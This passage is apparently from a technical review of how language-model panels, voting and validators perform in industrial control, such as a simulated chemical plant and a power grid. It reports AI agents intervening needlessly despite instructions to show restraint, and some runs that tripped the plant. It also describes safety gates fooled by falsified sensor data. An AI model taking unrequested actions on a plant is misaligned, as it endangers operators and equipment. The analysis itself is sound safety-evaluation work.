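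Always siding with the dissenter would have corrected 175 wrong answers but made 511 right ones wrong. He and colleagues therefore trained a program to decide when to overturn the majority. The program uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position, which side introduced new arguments and how often models endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of these features by assessing the arguments without access to the right answer. A set of decision trees then converts all the features into a probability that the dissenter is right.

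The program overturns the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues set this threshold separately for each benchmark, between 0.60 and 0.94, and required the program to keep at least 95 per cent of correct majorities. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

GPT-4o did worse when it read the debates and ruled on them itself. It overturned 164 majorities, only 70 of them correctly, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. But its success rate of 43 per cent is well above the 25.5 per cent expected from overturning splits at random, so it recognised some correct dissenters. It also intervened too readily. Overturning raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are correct, and GPT-4o had no tuned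 threshold to limit them.

The program's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same predictions they used to report the results. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The underlying scores are also oddly low. The three models' majority was right on 70.8 per cent of the school mathematics questions, while in Choi and colleagues' test, five copies of the much smaller Qwen model reached 94 per cent on questions from the same benchmark. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the software may have misread some answers, so the 25.5 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. Training such a program would also require hundreds of past disagreements with known answers, more than most plants could collect.

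### A language model as arbiter of fault diagnoses

Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, applied arbitration to faults in rotating machinery. A statistical classifier first makes a diagnosis from vibration measurements and states its confidence. A language model that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then receives the measurements, charts of the vibration and the classifier's diagnosis, and makes its own. Its confidence is the share of its repeated answers that name the same fault. A fixed rule compares the two:

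- If the diagnoses match and the higher confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the diagnosis.
- If they differ, the system accepts the language model's diagnosis, provided that its confidence reaches the threshold and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin.
- In all other cases the system gives no diagnosis and asks for a manual review or more data.

The system was right in 95.7 per cent of about 210 test cases, compared with 67.1 per cent for the classifier alone and 79.3 per cent for a neural network. Wu describes the data in one place as coming from a real industrial environment and in another as simulated.

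This accuracy does not show that the arbitration works, because Wu gives no separate figure for cases where the two diagnoses conflicted and no score for the language model alone, which might have done just as well. Some of the reliability figures are also inconsistent. By Wu's definitions, two of the measures should add up to 1, but they are 0.098 and 0.992 for the final system.

Under this rule, the system never adopts the classifier's answer when the two models disagree. It either abstains or accepts the language model's answer, so a confident mistake by the language model goes through. The resampling experiments showed that a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer, so its confidence is a weak safeguard. In one of Wu's examples, the language model correctly diagnosed a loose part with 85 per cent confidence, but by its own description the pattern it cited indicated "looseness or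 misalignment".

On the reactor, a heat-balance program might show that the reported temperature is physically impossible while the language model diagnoses concentrated feed with high confidence. Wu's rule could then discard the program's warning. A safer rule would call for another measurement when the two conflict, whichever is more confident.

### Groups that settle on a false record

Models that share a memory can also agree because they keep copying the same mistake. In a reactor's control system, the memory might record a feed valve as shut when it is open. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, represented such a memory as 16 copies of one entry with two possible values, 14 of them wrong. At each ordinary step, a language model read three copies picked at random, and a program replaced one copy with the model's conclusion.

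If the model follows the majority of what it reads, it writes the wrong value with probability 3x² − 2x³, where x is the share of copies that are wrong, the same formula as for a 2oo3 vote. Errors tend to spread when more than half of the copies are wrong and die out when fewer are. GPT-4.1 mini almost always followed the majority, giving the wrong value in 95 of 96 tests when two of the three copies were wrong and in 2 of 96 when one was.

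Checking one random copy at a time against the true source is an inefficient way to correct errors. For a model that follows the majority, Gupta calculates that nine checks bring the expected share of wrong copies below half, but the group then has only a 52 per cent chance of recovering. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 23 checks, more than the number of copies, because some checks test copies that are already right and the remaining errors can spread again. In experiments with two language models and 12 checks per run, Gupta found no reliable difference between checking early, late or at regular intervals.

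Reading the source once and writing the value to all 16 copies removes the error completely. In a plant, rebuilding the snapshot from its sources in every cycle has the same effect, as long as the models do not also pass notes from one cycle to the next. This works only if the source is right.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A split vote is best used as a trigger to gather evidence or call an operator, because it does not show which model is right. In the blind vote on all 600 programs, Shu's panel was right on 65 per cent of the four-to-three votes and 86 per cent of the rest. Reviewing only the four-to-three votes, 16 per cent of the programs, would have found about a third of the errors.

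Reviewing every split is less efficient. Among the 291 programs that Shu followed throughout, reviewers would have had to check 60 per cent to find two-thirds of the errors, which is hardly better than choosing programs at random. The models were already unanimous on the other third of the errors before any discussion. A three-model panel cannot review only the narrowest splits, because any split that produces a majority is two to one.

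After a debate, a split vote may not mean that the majority is more likely to be wrong. Each question in the pronoun task in He and colleagues' study has only two possible answers, so we can also calculate from their figures how often unanimous answers were wrong. On this task, the majority was wrong in 14 per cent of split votes, and unanimous answers were wrong in 16 per cent of cases. Across all six benchmarks, a perfect rule for choosing between the majority and the dissenter would still have left 15.7 per cent of the questions wrong, about three-fifths of the majority's errors.

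A plant should therefore base its disagreement alarm on the models' first answers, before the models discuss or review them. It should still run a unanimous vote through the deterministic validator and compare it with an independent measurement, because disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share.

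## Tests of AI models on simulated and laboratory plants

A model that controls a plant changes the readings it will receive next. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested how language models handle this by connecting them to a simulated plant for 48 simulated hours at a time. The models could serve as members of a panel, but in this study each worked alone.

### Four configurations on a simulated chemical plant

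The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case based on a real chemical process. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that purifies the product). It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper becomes too full or too empty.

Basic control loops keep the plant steady in normal running. Its published control scheme adds two protections. One corrects the mix of reactants in the feed, and the other cuts production as the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi switched both off for the baseline and on for a reference controller. The language models started with both off but could switch them on. They could also change nine setpoints and use four prepared procedures, such as a 25 per cent production cut.

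Alhazmi tested each controller on 13 scenarios. In five, basic control could handle the disturbance, and the right response was to leave the plant alone. Another five tripped the plant every time under basic control. The last three required a change of product grade that basic control could not follow. Each controller ran every scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes per controller. A trip or a shutdown counted as a failure.

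| Controller | Episodes within limits | Named the right cause at least once | Proposals that failed fixed limits | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 of 39 | – | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 of 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 33 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 32 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 30 | 27 | $0.67 |
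| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 29 | 13 | $0.07 |

All four configurations clearly beat basic control, but the differences among them are too small to rank them. The final diagnosis was right less often than the diagnosis column suggests, because the column counts an episode as correct if any of up to 12 calls named the right cause.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because switching on the existing protections was enough to solve the five dangerous scenarios. A fixed table of rules could therefore match the models. Alhazmi acknowledges that a fault with no prepared remedy would be a harder test. The models' caution also reduced the reactant feed. In the dangerous scenarios, Sonnet-5 at high effort kept the peak pressure slightly lower than the reference controller did, but it fed the reactor about 19 per cent less reactant.

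### How three runs ended in a trip

Sonnet-5 at low effort lost control of the plant in the hardest scenario, where the feed composition changed during high production (the case of the misdiagnosed sticking valve described earlier). The model switched on the protection that cuts production, but the stripper still overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model switched on the feed correction instead. It predicted that this would temporarily upset the vessel levels, and it cut production in stages until they settled.

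GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario that needed no action. The feed composition was varying at random, and the reactor pressure was normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both protections, cut production and moved setpoints. The stripper ran empty after 16.5 hours.

In GLM-5.2's other trip, the first diagnosis was correct and the model switched on the feed correction. It then diagnosed instead a loss of feed that had not happened. Its further setpoint changes overfilled the stripper.

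Alhazmi treats these as three separate mechanisms, which is fair as an account of the reasoning, but physically all three runs ended at a limit on the stripper's level. The validator approved every action because it checked each one separately and looked only six hours ahead, while the trouble built up over a longer sequence. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole trajectory. A program that blocked further changes while the stripper's level was drifting towards a limit might have helped in all three runs, regardless of the model's diagnosis.

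### Removing the validator

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes for Sonnet-5 at high effort without the validator's simulation, and again with no validator at all. The plant stayed within its limits in every episode both times. In the original runs, the simulation had never vetoed an action. The validator's fixed limits had blocked three proposals, all at or just beyond the edge of the permitted range, and applying those proposals unchanged did not change the outcome.

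Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model and not from the validator filtering out bad ones. That seems right for this configuration, but it is weak evidence that a plant could do without a validator. The experiment used Sonnet-5 at high effort, the configuration in which the validator had the least to do. GLM-5.2 made nine times as many proposals that broke the fixed limits, and nobody tested it without the checks. Even without the compulsory check, the model could still choose to try out an action in the simulator before proposing it, and the restricted menu stayed in place.

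In the OperAItor simulations described earlier, fixed checks roughly halved the number of plant stops that the smallest model caused or did not prevent. The benefit of a validator probably depends on how often the model makes errors that the validator can detect.

### What a vote would have added

Alhazmi did not run a vote. When Sonnet-5 at high effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each worked alone, only GLM-5.2 ever tripped the plant. This favours voting, because on a panel of these three models, the other two could have outvoted GLM-5.2.

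Sonnet-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each had a perfect score, so no panel could have beaten them on this test. The panel would only have protected against choosing the wrong model, and it would have cost about $3.06 per episode, more than 40 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone.

A perfect score on 39 episodes is also compatible with a substantial failure rate. If the episodes were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Since the three repeats of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, 13 is arguably the fairer count, which raises the limit to about 21 per cent. The trips are also too few to show whether different models fail on the same cases. GLM-5.2 failed twice and Sonnet-5 at low effort once, with no failures in common, but only about 0.05 shared failures would be expected if the models failed independently.

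#### Separate runs cannot be combined

Once two models take different actions, the plants they control are in different states. Sonnet-5's third decision responded to conditions that its first two decisions had already changed, and GLM-5.2 never saw those conditions. Counting the models' votes at each hour of the saved runs therefore can't show how a panel would have performed.

Voting on each step separately can also break up a plan. In the hardest scenario, Sonnet-5 at high effort combined the feed correction with production cuts, because the correction temporarily upsets the vessel levels. If a panel of three models agreed to switch on the correction, but one proposed a large cut, another a small one and the third none, the voter would release the correction without the cuts that contain the upset. In Alhazmi's setup, the correction could not be switched off again during an episode. A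 panel that controls such a plant should vote on the correction and the cuts together.

#### Unnecessary actions

The 42 unnecessary interventions in 60 episodes are less encouraging for a panel. Each of the four configurations ran 15 episodes that needed no action. Even if Sonnet-5 at low effort intervened in all 15 of its episodes, the three panel members made at least 27 of the 42 interventions, so at least six of the 15 episodes had interventions by two or more members.

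The models may have intervened at different times or in different ways, in which case a vote would have blocked the interventions. Whole-episode counts don't show whether this happened. With a check every two hours, an episode uses all 12 permitted calls. If errors are independent from call to call, a model that wrongly proposes an action in 10 per cent of its calls will intervene at least once in 72 per cent of episodes, close to the observed 70 per cent. If errors are also independent between models, a two-out-of-three vote lowers this to at most 29 per cent. But if all three models react to the same harmless fluctuation in the same snapshot, the vote prevents almost none of these interventions.

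The models plausibly share a tendency to intervene, because an alarm or an unusual trend in the prompt can lead them to propose a remedy. They intervened even though they were instructed to show restraint when a disturbance would correct itself. Most of these interventions did no harm, but they might on a plant with less margin than this one.

The opposite error also occurred in one of the grade changes, where Sonnet-5 at high effort did nothing in all three repeats when the summary left out the gap between product and target, the omission described earlier. Three votes from that model would all have been to hold, so no voting rule could have corrected the error. Adding the gap to the summary cut the final error from 13.6 to 0.2 percentage points.

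The measurements in Alhazmi's study were noisy, but Alhazmi injected no sensor faults, so the study gives no evidence about how a panel performs when all its members read the same false value.

A direct test would query all three models at every call, apply the winning action to a single simulated plant, and compare the result with each model working alone. If one model trips the plant in 5 per cent of episodes, it would take roughly 900 episodes with the panel and 900 without it to show that the panel halves that rate. At the listed prices, with GLM-5.2 as the single model, the model fees would be about $3,400. Writing hundreds of scenarios that differ in more than their noise would be harder. A cheaper first test would give the other models snapshots saved from one model's runs and ask what they would do next. This would measure how often the models propose the same unnecessary action,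 but not what the plant would do afterwards.

### Several plans for dismantling a battery

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) compared one proposed plan with several. The system controls two robot arms that take apart electric-vehicle batteries. A camera program identifies screws, cables, battery modules and other parts, and turns their positions into text. An operator types a request, such as removing one module, and the language model lists, in order, the parts to remove. The model must add steps the operator left out, such as removing the screws that hold the module down.

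The system generates one, three or six candidate lists using Qwen3-32B with different random seeds. The same model, under different instructions, then acts as a verifier and selects the first list that satisfies all its rules. It is instructed not to merge or repair lists. Finally, a short program deletes any part that does not appear in the camera's text. The candidates do not vote, so with six candidates, a plan can go ahead even if the other five differ from it.

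The researchers used 600 requests about 200 real scenes and ran each request three times in each of five arrangements.

| Candidate lists | Checks | Whole list correct | First part correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s |
| 3 | Verifier | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s |
| 3 | Verifier and program | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s |
| 6 | Verifier | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s |
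| 6 | Verifier and program | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s |

The full system removed about a quarter of the errors in whole lists and took almost six times as long. One computer ran all the candidates, so running them on separate machines would probably shorten the delay. The program that deletes non-existent parts added 0.8 to 0.9 points in about 0.2 seconds. Increasing the number of candidates from three to six added about 3 points but took more than 10 seconds.

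These gains are far below what six independent attempts could achieve. If each list independently had a 76 per cent chance of being correct, at least one of six would be correct 99.98 per cent of the time. Either the candidates often made the same mistakes, as would be expected from the resampling experiments, or the verifier often passed over a correct list. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. It also did not test a single candidate with a verifier, so some of the improvement may come from the checking rather than the extra candidates.

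Three candidates with a verifier did slightly worse than one candidate alone at choosing the first part to remove, but Erdogan and colleagues report this comparison as a significant gain. They also count the three runs of each request as separate evidence in their tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

The researchers used a single model partly because only one proved reliable. They screened eight freely available models with five trials each, and only Qwen3-32B followed the instructions every time. Three others succeeded in about 40 per cent of trials, and four never did. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows a practical difficulty with using different models, since each additional one has to answer reliably in the required format for its vote to count.

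#### The seven-person pilot

Seven volunteers who had never controlled a robot then used the full system with six candidates. Each typed one request for each arm, checked the proposed lists and pressed a button to start. All 14 plans matched what the volunteers wanted. The volunteers took 198 seconds on average to reach an approved plan, compared with 300 seconds for an expert who entered the positions by hand. This comparison is rough because the expert's three runs were not matched to the volunteers' runs. The volunteers rated their workload at about 15 out of 100.

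Fourteen successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19 per cent, so the pilot does not show that the system is more reliable than the 82 per cent in the larger test. The pilot also relied on a volunteer to approve every plan, and the volunteer could see the camera image, which the language model could not. If the camera program missed a screw, all six lists would leave it out and the final program would find nothing to delete, but the volunteer might have noticed it.

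### Three fault specialists in place of one model

In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues tested single-model and multi-model designs at Hitachi's American research laboratory. They simulated an air-conditioning system with nine sensors and three possible faults: a refrigerant leak, a failing compressor and a blocked filter. One design used a single model to decide which faults were present, while the other used three copies of the model, each looking for one of the faults.

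This design assigns the models different roles instead of having them vote. The table gives ranges of results across several ways of presenting the data. Recall is the share of real faults that the system reported, and precision is the share of reported faults that were real. The F1 score combines the two.

| Model and design | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one model | 0.71–0.76 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.67–0.69 |
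| GPT-4o, three specialists | 0.94–0.95 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one model | 0.32–0.36 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.64–0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, three specialists | 0.95–0.97 | 0.28–0.29 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.28–0.29 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the specialists' higher F1 scores that they work better. With GPT-4o, the F1 advantage was 0.01 to 0.03, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points. A rule that never reported a fault had an accuracy of 0.71, so one that always reported every fault would have an accuracy of 0.29. The three specialists using the smaller model had accuracies of 0.28 to 0.29 because they reported faults almost every time, so their results are worse than their F1 scores suggest.

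A model asked to look for one particular fault seems to report it too readily. The single model, which had to consider all three explanations together, was more selective. This is a reason not to give each model on the example reactor's panel one suspected cause to investigate and then act on any positive answer. Assigning specialists may still be useful if a false alarm only prompts another measurement.

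The same bias appeared in a simpler task, where the models only had to say whether the latest hour looked abnormal. The best scores, a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.73, imply that the model flagged nearly every hour. A basic statistical rule did the same and scored slightly higher. In a separate test with a recurring filter fault, most configurations kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period, despite receiving corrections to their earlier answers.

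GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano are old models, and the test used one simulated system with one prompt per design, so the recall and accuracy figures are not a reliable guide to current models. The tendency to report a fault is less likely to be due to the models' age, because the much newer models Alhazmi tested also intervened when nothing was wrong.

### A language model above a diagnostic tool

Many industrial designs put a language model on top of conventional diagnostic software and let the model give the final answer. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on diagnosing 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. The conventional tool was a simple statistical classifier trained on 300 labelled runs.

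Each model first diagnosed a run from a numerical summary of its 52 variables. It then answered the identical prompt again, to measure how often its answer changed by chance. In a third call, it also received the classifier's diagnosis. Across all models, only the classifier had been right in 295 cases, and only the language model in 99. The table shows how often the final answer in these cases did not follow the correct source.

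| Arrangement | Correct | Classifier's corrections missed (of 295) | Model's right answers lost (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% | – | – |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% | – | – |
| Model sees the classifier's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| The same, with its own first diagnosis shown as well | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |

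The classifier improved the language models' performance, but the combination performed worse than the classifier alone. Most of the loss came from models that ignored the classifier's correct diagnoses. Reminding a model of its first answer worsened the problem by making it keep that answer more often. A model that has already given its own answer may therefore be a poor reviewer of other answers.

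The models differed widely in how readily they deferred to the classifier. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections, but gave up 9 of its 12 right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of 15 corrections and kept all 15 of its right answers. Increasing the reasoning effort of four of the models improved their own diagnoses by about 5 points and the combined result by only about 2, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

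Kim notes that the prompt may have encouraged the models to discount the classifier by describing its diagnosis as a prior rather than as physical evidence. The study also covers only six conditions. But the problem occurred with more than one prompt and with a different type of classifier. In 22 comparisons on vibration data from machine bearings, the combination was clearly better than its stronger part in one and clearly worse in three, and the other 18 were inconclusive.

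#### Comparing the two answers with a program

Kim's counts also show how a plain consensus check would have performed with the same two sources. Claude Opus 5.5 and the classifier were each right on 125 of the 150 runs (83 per cent). Both were right on 110 and both were wrong on 10. A program that accepted only matching diagnoses would have answered on 110 to 120 runs, depending on how many of the shared errors matched, and at least 92 per cent of those answers would have been right. The other 30 to 40 runs, at least a fifth of the total, would have gone to an operator.

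This result is encouraging for pairing a language model with a different kind of program, but the errors were still not independent. If they had been, both sources would have been wrong on the same run about 4 times instead of 10. Over all seven models, the excess was proportionally smaller, with 76 shared errors against an expected 62. Kim also chose a classifier that disagreed with the language models often enough to study, so another pair might complement each other less.

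Of the 25 runs the classifier got wrong, 14 were normal runs in which it reported a fault, and the language models often rejected these false alarms. So language models do not always lean towards finding a fault. They may do so less when asked to label a run than when given a set of actions and an alarm.

On 20 cases using data from a commercial tool for etching semiconductor wafers, three models initially made 23 correct diagnoses in total. They abandoned six of these after receiving a deliberately false suggestion, but none when the question was repeated without it. Letting panel members read one another's diagnoses would expose them to the same kind of influence.

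### One proposer and a fixed validator

Researchers at Imperial College London have instead mostly used a single chain of agents to propose an action and fixed software to test it. Their earlier system, described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, held the average temperature of the two-heater laboratory rig about as well as a conventional PID controller. It handled the rig's behaviour much less well without the loop that rejected actions and had the agents try again. Alhazmi's validator, by contrast, did not change the outcome. These results fit the idea that weaker models gain more from checks, although the tasks were very different.

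A later version gives the model a structured database of the plant that lists the valves and pumps belonging to each operating state. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested it on a simulated copy of a laboratory unit that fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. The monitoring software supplied the name of the fault, so the language models only had to choose the recovery. One agent selected the next operating state and another selected the equipment to switch on.

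In ten runs on each of the five faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded all 50 times, taking 33 seconds on average, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded 41 times. All nine failures involved a worn pump or a faulty sensor. With the worn pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything it needed but often started the worn pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it chose a bypass although the normal route was still usable. As before, the errors were unnecessary actions, and neither model left out equipment that the plan required.

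Feedback from the validator did not reliably correct these errors. Of the GPT-4o-mini runs that needed a correction, 44 per cent recovered in the worn-pump case and 33 per cent in the faulty-sensor case, while all recovered for the other faults. The model seems to have consistently favoured the same actions in these two cases, so three copies of it might well have voted to start the worn pump. If GPT-4.1-mini had been on the panel, it would have reliably voted against, which could block the action under a unanimity rule but would lose a two-out-of-three vote. Vyas and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of limiting the second agent's choices to the equipment that belongs to the chosen state.

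Validators reject more proposals on a live plant than these simulations suggest. Alhazmi's validator rejected roughly 3 per cent of the proposals from Sonnet-5 at high effort and 16 per cent of those from GLM-5.2. In the air-conditioning runs described earlier, the safety layer rejected 25 of 61 commands, or 41 per cent. The rates do not measure the models' quality, because some of the air-conditioning rejections came from a conflict between the plant's documents and the rules for the runs. Alhazmi generated the instructions and the limits from the same configuration, which makes such a conflict unlikely. Three models reading the air-conditioning plant's documents could all have recommended the prohibited change, and their agreement would not have shown the operator whether the documents or the rules were right.

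## Tests and accidents in which every voter read the same false data

A vote compares the panel's interpretations of the snapshot but does not check whether the snapshot is accurate. In the earlier example, a drifted thermometer reads 84 °C when the true temperature is 91 °C. Every competent model gives the answer that suits 84 °C, and better models do so more reliably.

A model can catch the false reading only by comparing it with something that does not depend on the thermometer. One option is the coolant, which absorbs heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and the reactor. If the coolant averages 40 °C, the reported difference is 44 degrees and the true one is 51, so the coolant carries away 16 per cent more heat than would be expected from the reported temperature. A model could calculate this from the coolant's flow and how much it warms, but only if the snapshot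 includes the coolant temperatures. The calculation also relies on a recorded figure for how easily heat passes through the reactor wall. If that figure is 16 per cent too high, the expected heat matches the heat actually carried away, and the drift goes undetected.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* calls it a "shared-evidence failure" when a check approves an unsafe action because it relied on the same corrupted data or records as the proposer.

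### Two frozen sensors on an airliner

Hardware voting systems have failed in this way. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a threshold.

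An interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), includes the manufacturer's analysis of what happened. All three sensors worked at take-off. Eight minutes later, in air at −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5° and stayed there for an hour and a half. The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and would reject one that strayed too far. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two in their calculations, so the correct reading from sensor 3 had no effect on the result.

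The threshold falls as the aircraft speeds up, and by Mach 0.675 it had dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen value. The autopilot tolerates an excess of up to one degree, but the co-pilot, who had seen the speed display behaving oddly, switched it off, and the protection acted at once. The nose swung from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, although the co-pilot was pulling back on the stick. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower than before. Nobody was injured, and BFU classes the event as a serious incident.

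The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The aircraft was already well into its descent, so the rejection did not cause the descent, but it probably misdirected the search for the fault. The aircraft's fault display pointed to sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested checking the three values and, if necessary, switching off the unit connected to that sensor. The crew switched the unit off, nothing changed, and they turned it back on. The technicians then reviewed the values and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The pilots had been holding the stick back for most of an hour by the time the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which changed the flight controls to a mode without the protection.

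A median would not have helped, because the middle reading of the three would have been a frozen one unless the sound reading fell between the two frozen ones. But other instruments contradicted the frozen sensors. The nose was 3.5° below the horizon, and a descent of 4,000 feet a minute at the aircraft's speed means a path roughly 5° below the horizontal. If we ignore vertical wind, the air was meeting the aircraft at about 2°, not 4.5°.

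The three sensors had the same part number and manufacturer. An examination found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. Three sensors of one design in the same cold air have much the same weakness as three answers from one language model. Airbus published a procedure for switching off the protection, and the European regulator made it mandatory the next day. EASA's later directive, *Navigation* (2015), concerns replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

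### A drift that no agent noticed

A 2026 trial at the Swedish research institute RISE included a sensor fault, which Alhazmi's simulated plant did not. The trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reports that AI agents had to monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually drifted from the true value, none of the tested models identified the fault, and no alarm sounded even though the simulated timber was damaged.

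Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the trial, and its results may not apply to the strongest current models. But a failure by every tested model matters more for a panel than a failure by one, because the other models could outvote the one that failed.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, blames the tools, since an agent's performance depends on the data they provide. RISE is developing ways to attach a description to each sensor that states what it measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are plausible. A reading of 50 degrees, for example, is normal in a timber dryer but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

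Checking readings against a plausible range will catch a sensor that suddenly reads 500 degrees, but a drifting sensor can be wrong for a long time while staying within its range. On the example reactor, 84 °C and 91 °C are both plausible. The description of where each sensor is may be more useful, because an agent could use it to work out which other readings should change with the suspect one.

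### A safety gate with the same data as the proposer

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* measures how often shared evidence leads to unsafe approvals, and how far separate evidence can prevent them. The study simulates a distribution grid, the local network that carries electricity to homes and businesses. Solar plants raise the voltage around them, so the grid operator caps how much power each may export. An AI agent or other software can ask to raise some of these caps. A request is unsafe if granting it would push the voltage anywhere on the network outside 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value. In these cases, the risk was exceeding the upper limit.

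A fixed program, called the gate, approves or rejects each request. The operator cannot measure the voltage at every point, so software estimates it from substation sensors, the solar plants' own reports and forecasts of demand. The gate adds the voltage rise that a computer model of the grid predicts and approves the request if the total is within the limit. It also runs standard tests for readings that contradict one another. The proposer uses the same estimate and grid model.

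Each of the 1,654 requests would have ended just below or just above the limit, and a hidden simulation of the true grid determined which. With sound data, the gate approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of the safe ones.

In the study's next test, an attacker controlled the solar plants' reports and made small changes that were consistent with one another. The gate now approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests. The checks for contradictory readings rarely reacted, because the grid had few other instruments to compare with the solar reports.

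The table compares several remedies. The figures for unsafe approvals come from 147 unsafe requests with falsified reports, and those for false rejections from 148 safe requests with sound data.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same data as the proposer | 95% | 3% |
| Same data, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same data, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
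| Asks the solar plants for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares separate meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the result from separate meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates, then tries part of the change | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the solar plants again barely helped, since the attacker could repeat the false answer. A stricter limit helped only by also blocking most safe requests, and an attacker who knows the new limit can stay just inside it. The large improvement came from smart meters at customers' premises, whose readings reached the operator through a channel the attacker did not control.

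### The separate-meter check as one inequality

For each of four smart meters near the change, the gate tests whether

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the falsified estimate puts a house at 1.036 times the nominal voltage, and raising the caps would add 0.012. The shared-data gate calculates 1.048 and approves the request. The smart meter reads 1.041, so the separate check calculates 1.053 and rejects it.

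Comparing the meter with the estimate would probably have missed this. The two differ by 0.005, but the meter's error has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a difference of this size is too common to justify an alarm. The inequality works better because it recalculates whether the action is safe without using the estimated voltage, so it does not depend on detecting an error in the estimate.

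The same check can be applied to the reactor. In the earlier time budget, the temperature rises another 3 °C before extra cooling stops the warming, and it must stay below 92 °C. The drifted thermometer reads 84 °C, which gives a peak of 84 + 3 = 87 °C, so the panel's recommendation passes. If a separate thermometer reads 91 °C, the peak is 94 °C and the check blocks the recommendation. Because holding the current settings would be worse, the plant then needs a stronger remedy.

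The grid check rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, but every safe request in the test lay within 1 per cent of the limit. Without the trial step, the check rejected 56 per cent of the safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away, because small meter errors matter only when the margin is small. On the reactor, if the separate thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the true peak would be 91 °C, the check would wrongly reject about one action in six.

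Adding meters makes the check reject more requests, both unsafe and safe. In the version with the trial step, the check let through 19 per cent of the unsafe requests with one meter, 3 per cent with four and 0.2 per cent with sixteen. False rejections rose from 11 per cent with one meter to 37 per cent with sixteen, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit.

#### Giving the separate reading a veto

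The study also tested feeding the same four smart-meter readings into the software that estimates the voltages, so that every later step would benefit from them. It set both gates to reject a similar share of safe requests. On cases not used for tuning, the gate using the improved estimate approved 32 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the gate using the inequality.

The estimating software weighs each reading against the others, and the false solar reports outweighed the four meters, which typically moved the estimate only 16 per cent of the way back towards the true value. In the example above, that would raise the estimate from 1.036 to 1.0368, and the gate would still approve the request at 1.0488.

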